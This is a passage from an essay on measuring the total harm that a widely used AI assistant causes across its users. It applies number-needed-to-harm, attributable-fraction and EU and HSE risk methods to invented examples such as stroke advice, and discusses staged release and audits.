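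The curve itself is still useful because it can show the difference between the two systems that each have a million users, an average of about 1,000 victims a year and a correlation of 0.01. The occasional system harms 11,000 people in one year out of eleven, while the steady one harms about 990 every year and has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of harming all its users.

| Victims in a year | Chance with the occasional system | Chance with the steady system |
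|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 1 in 11 | Almost certain |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 500,000 or more | None | 1 in 100,000 |

A company might protect users of the occasional system by preparing for one bad year in eleven. For the steady system, it should reduce the everyday harm and separately look for anything that could fail for everyone.

A grid of severity against likelihood shows none of this. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) contains one that national authorities use to rate dangerous products. The grid has four levels of severity, based largely on how well the victim can recover, and eight bands of probability over the product's lifetime.

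Suppose people use the assistant with the dosage error for five years, giving each about a one-in-20,000 chance of liver damage. If the damage counts as severity level 3, which includes permanent loss of function, the grid rates the risk as medium. As on any risk matrix, the number of users doesn't affect the rating. If waiting counted as a level 1 harm, the grid would rate the confirmation screen as high risk, because every user is certain to wait.

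The omission is deliberate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contains the earlier guidelines for rating products, explains that probability does not account for the millions of items sold. Authorities consider that number when they later decide what to do. If many people use a product, even a single "less-than-serious risk may require quick action".

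Separating the two steps is sensible, but it works only if someone carries out the second.

### Counting the cases a system causes

Public health has simple measures for linking a person's risk to a population's losses. The *number needed to harm* is the number of people who must be exposed, on average, for one more person to suffer a harm over a given period:

number needed to harm = 1 / (r₁ − r₀)

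As in the formula for attributable harm, r₁ is the harm rate with the exposure and r₀ is the rate without it. In the chatbot example, where users have 1,000 psychotic episodes per million instead of 980, the number needed to harm is 50,000. Dividing the number of users by 50,000 gives 0.2 extra episodes a year for a service with 10,000 users and 16,000 for one with 800 million.

The number needed to harm is awkward to use when the evidence is weak. If the true difference could be anything from 10 fewer episodes per million users to 50 more, the number needed to harm could be anything from 20,000 to infinity, or the chatbot could be preventing up to one episode per 100,000 users. In such cases, the assessor should report the difference itself.

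The *population attributable fraction* is the share of all cases that would not have happened without the exposure. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, give the formula as

(O − E) / O

where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the exposure. Using data from around 1950, the epidemiologist Richard Doll calculated 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales, of which 1,875 would have happened without smoking. The fraction is therefore (11,189 − 1,875) / 11,189, or 83%.

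Researchers can also calculate it as p × (1 − 1/RR), where p is the share of cases in which the person was exposed and RR is the relative risk, r₁ divided by r₀. In the chatbot example RR is about 1.02, so if half of the people who have psychotic episodes use the chatbot, the chatbot accounts for about 1% of episodes. The *attributable burden* is the number of attributable cases multiplied by the severity of each, often measured in years of healthy life lost.

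These formulas estimate a causal effect only if researchers have adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed people. They also estimate what would happen if the exposure disappeared completely and nothing else changed. But if a chatbot closed, many of its users would presumably move to another. Mansournia and Altman describe a more realistic measure, the generalised impact fraction, which estimates how many cases a partial change would prevent. It suits a company considering changing a default setting rather than closing its service.

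### A worked assessment

Suppose an assistant with 600 million users sometimes tells people with early signs of a stroke that they can wait until morning to get care. Delayed treatment can leave them with permanent brain damage. The company wants to know how much harm this causes and whether a stronger warning would help.

The figures below are invented. The last column shows how the total changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their middle estimates.

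| Input | Middle estimate | Range | Years of healthy life lost annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: users in a year | 600 million | 545–660 million | 1,090–1,320 |
| Exposure: users who consult the assistant during a stroke | 50 per million | 33–75 per million | 800–1,800 |
| Share of these people whom it tells to wait, and who do | 10% | 5–20% | 600–2,400 |
| Share of these delays attributable to the assistant | 20% | 5–80% | 300–4,800 |
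| Severity: healthy life lost per person | 2 years | 1–4 years | 600–2,400 |

With the middle estimates, 30,000 people consult the assistant during a stroke and 3,000 of them wait because it said they could, or would have waited anyway. The harm rate is therefore five per million users. The delay is attributable to the assistant in 600 of these cases, and the total loss is

600 million × 50/1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 2 = 1,200 years of healthy life a year

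The attributable share adds the most uncertainty, changing the estimate by a factor of 16 between the bottom and top of its range. Transcripts can't show this share, because many people with strokes wait for hours even when they ask no one. Reach has a large effect on the total but adds little uncertainty, because the company can count its users.

If every input were at its lowest value, the total would be about 45 years, and if every input were at its highest, about 32,000. Both are very unlikely. Suppose instead that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the errors are independent, and that each input is as likely to be, say, twice the middle estimate as half of it. The assessor can then combine the factors by which the inputs might be wrong:

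ln F = √[(ln 1.1)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 1.75

This gives F ≈ 5.7, so the 90% range for the total is about 200 to 7,000 years. The average is roughly 2,000 years, which is higher than the middle estimate because the range extends further above that estimate than below it. If the company must publish one figure for expected harm, it should use the average, but publishing the range would be more honest.

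The number needed to harm is one million, which would look negligible on a chart of individual risks. But the assistant harms one in 50 of the people who consult it during a stroke. HSE recommends assessing hazards for several hypothetical people, including the person most exposed, so that an average doesn't hide such a group.

Correlation adds little in this case. Strokes happen independently, and the victims live in different places, so they don't overwhelm any one hospital. But if a bad update raised the share of people who wrongly wait from 10% to 50%, and the company took a month to notice, that month would have about 250 victims instead of 50. One such update every five years would add an average of 40 victims a year, or about 7%.

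The company can reverse the advice quickly, but it can't reverse the brain damage. Each week of delay harms about 12 more people.

Whether the fix is worth making could depend on the harm it does to other users. Suppose another 1.5 million users a year describe similar symptoms without having a stroke. A broad warning telling everyone with such symptoms to call an ambulance would prevent 80% of the harm, or 960 lost years of healthy life, but it would also send 300,000 people to hospital unnecessarily. If each unnecessary trip is as bad as losing one day of healthy life, together they are as bad as losing about 820 years, nearly as much as the warning saves. The warning does more good than harm only if the attributable share is above about 17%.

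A narrower fix would have the assistant ask about facial drooping, weak arms and slurred speech before deciding how urgently to advise. Suppose it prevents 60% of the harm, or 720 years, and causes 30,000 unnecessary trips, a loss of about 82 years. The fix would be worthwhile even if the attributable share were only 2.3%, which is below the bottom of the range. The broad warning would be better only if the share were above about 62%. The company can introduce the narrow fix at once and reconsider the broad warning when it has better evidence.

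A supporter of limited aggregation may refuse to weigh a wasted day against lasting brain damage, and so prefer the broad warning. But if the unnecessary trips delayed ambulances for other patients, the assessor would have to count that as a grave harm too.

### The three invented cases under the four positions

The same approach shows where the four positions differ, but it doesn't settle how to rank the confirmation screen, the dosage error and the closed newsroom.

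| Position | Delay from the confirmation screen | Dosage error | Closed newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Worse than the dosage error, unless waiting counts for less than about 7% of lost life | Grave: 80,000 years of healthy life lost annually | Counts, but the loss to residents is hard to estimate |
| Limited aggregation | Cannot outweigh liver damage to known victims; versions differ when the victims are unknown | Grave: the injuries count together | Depends on how badly individual residents suffer |
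| Wide reach changes the kind of harm | Large in total, but ordinary in kind | Mostly a sum of separate injuries | The most serious case, because a town loses an institution |
| Strictest scrutiny for severe new capabilities | Ordinary product work | Urgent product work, outside the strictest process | A matter for ordinary law and policy |
| Common ground | Remove it if it serves no purpose | Correct the advice promptly | Investigate, but don't treat it like a weapons risk |

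All four positions support correcting the dosage advice, since the company can do so cheaply and users keep the rest of the service. None requires the company to treat the confirmation screen as a catastrophe, because even under full aggregation, which compares totals, two minutes of waiting isn't a disaster for anyone.

The sharpest disagreement is about what to work on first when the same engineers can't do everything. A supporter of full aggregation might start with the screen, while most supporters of limited aggregation who judge by eventual outcomes would start with the painkiller advice. Someone who applies the criteria of Hacker and colleagues would worry most about the newspaper, although removing the summaries might not bring it back.

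A company can write its assessment without first choosing a philosophy. It can report the risk to the most exposed users, the total harm across all users, the chance of a very bad year and any damage to shared institutions on separate lines. Readers with different views can then see the figures they care about. If the company combined the four into one score, it would have to decide how many minutes of users' lost time are as bad as the loss of a newspaper, and few readers would notice that it had made that decision.

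### What should follow a high score

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of estimates of total harm. Many also use *marginal risk*, the difference between a new model's risk and some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns about this approach. If the baseline keeps moving, total harm can grow unnoticed unless developers also estimate it directly. For example, if each new model causes 10% more harm than the last and the company accepts each increase as small, the harm is 2.6 times as great after ten releases.

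*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a company whose estimated risk crosses a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside experts. Even if the risk were below the unacceptable level, the company would still have to reduce it until further measures cost grossly more than they were worth. For a chokepoint system, a high total risk across all users should trigger these duties even if the risk to each user is low.

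Before release, a company can try to forecast faults that are too rare for its tests to reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, rather than just recording whether it did. The highest probabilities they find rise predictably as they test more questions, so they can extrapolate to much larger sets of questions. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

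A test of one million questions could therefore support a forecast for a billion. This is much better than waiting for a failure, but a service with a billion weekly users may receive a billion questions within days. The method also predicts only what a model will write, so the assessor still has to estimate what people will do with it.

Staged release then limits how many people an unexpected fault can reach, but the company has to monitor something common enough to measure. If the company in the stroke example released an update to 1% of its users, it would expect only about six people in that group to suffer an attributable injury over a year, so counting injuries for a week would reveal nothing. But about 300 people in the group would describe stroke-like symptoms each week. If the assistant suddenly started telling half of them to wait, reviewers could notice within a day or two.

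Before the release, the company should decide which result would make it stop the release and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise staff may spend the most important hours arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough. A rollback plan should also cover people who already received bad advice, for instance by messaging anyone who may still be following the wrong painkiller schedule.

Outside auditors should check the inputs as well as the arithmetic. A company that put the attributable share at 5% instead of 20% would cut its middle estimate for strokes from 1,200 years to 300 without making anyone safer. An auditor could ask for the evidence behind the 5% and recalculate the total with other values. HSE also reviews its decisions after a suitable interval to see whether the action worked and whether better data would have led to a different choice. A company could similarly compare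 last year's forecast with the cases it later found.

### False precision and too many minor harms

Critics can object that a calculation such as the one for strokes makes guesses look like measurements. HSE shares part of this concern. It warns that numerical estimates can mislead when used alone, and says assessments should "inform rather than to dictate decisions". In its COMAH guidance, HSE told inspectors to treat calculated values as a sign of the general level of societal risk.

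The objection is a good reason to publish ranges and to test whether the decision changes within them. In the stroke example, nobody knows the attributable share to within a factor of four, but the narrow fix is worthwhile across the whole range of estimates. A manager who calls the fault "rare" instead of giving a range is also guessing its frequency, and colleagues can't check whether they mean the same thing by the word.

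Some losses still don't fit into the calculation. If the assessor can't estimate the harm done when a newspaper closes, leaving it out has the same effect as counting it as zero. It is better to describe the harm, explain why there is no figure and decide separately what to do about it. When HSE knows little about how likely a serious harm is, it does something similar, and sometimes considers only the consequences.

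A more practical worry is that severe harms will get lost in a long list if a company counts every minor one. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines avoid this by rating a product according to its worst scenario. They argue that if authorities added risks together, the total would grow with every scenario an assessor invented. That is true of ratings such as "medium", but not of properly estimated numbers of injuries. If an assessor splits one scenario with 100 expected injuries into ten, the expected injuries still add up to 100.

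Most minor harms also need very little analysis. HSE expects operators to follow established good practice whatever the risk estimate, and under its COMAH guidance, operators needed deeper analysis only as risks came closer to the intolerable level. A company with 1,000 known faults could spend ten minutes on a rough estimate for each, which would take one person about a month. It could immediately correct the faults that are cheap to fix and fully assess only perhaps 20 with the largest total harm or the worst possible outcomes.

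The specialists who test whether a system helps with biological weapons shouldn't have to work through that list. They should keep their own staff, budget and power to stop a release, however many minor faults the product teams find. The label "catastrophic" should depend on how bad a single event could be and whether anyone could recover from it. A large total of small harms should be fixed promptly, but it shouldn't be called catastrophic.
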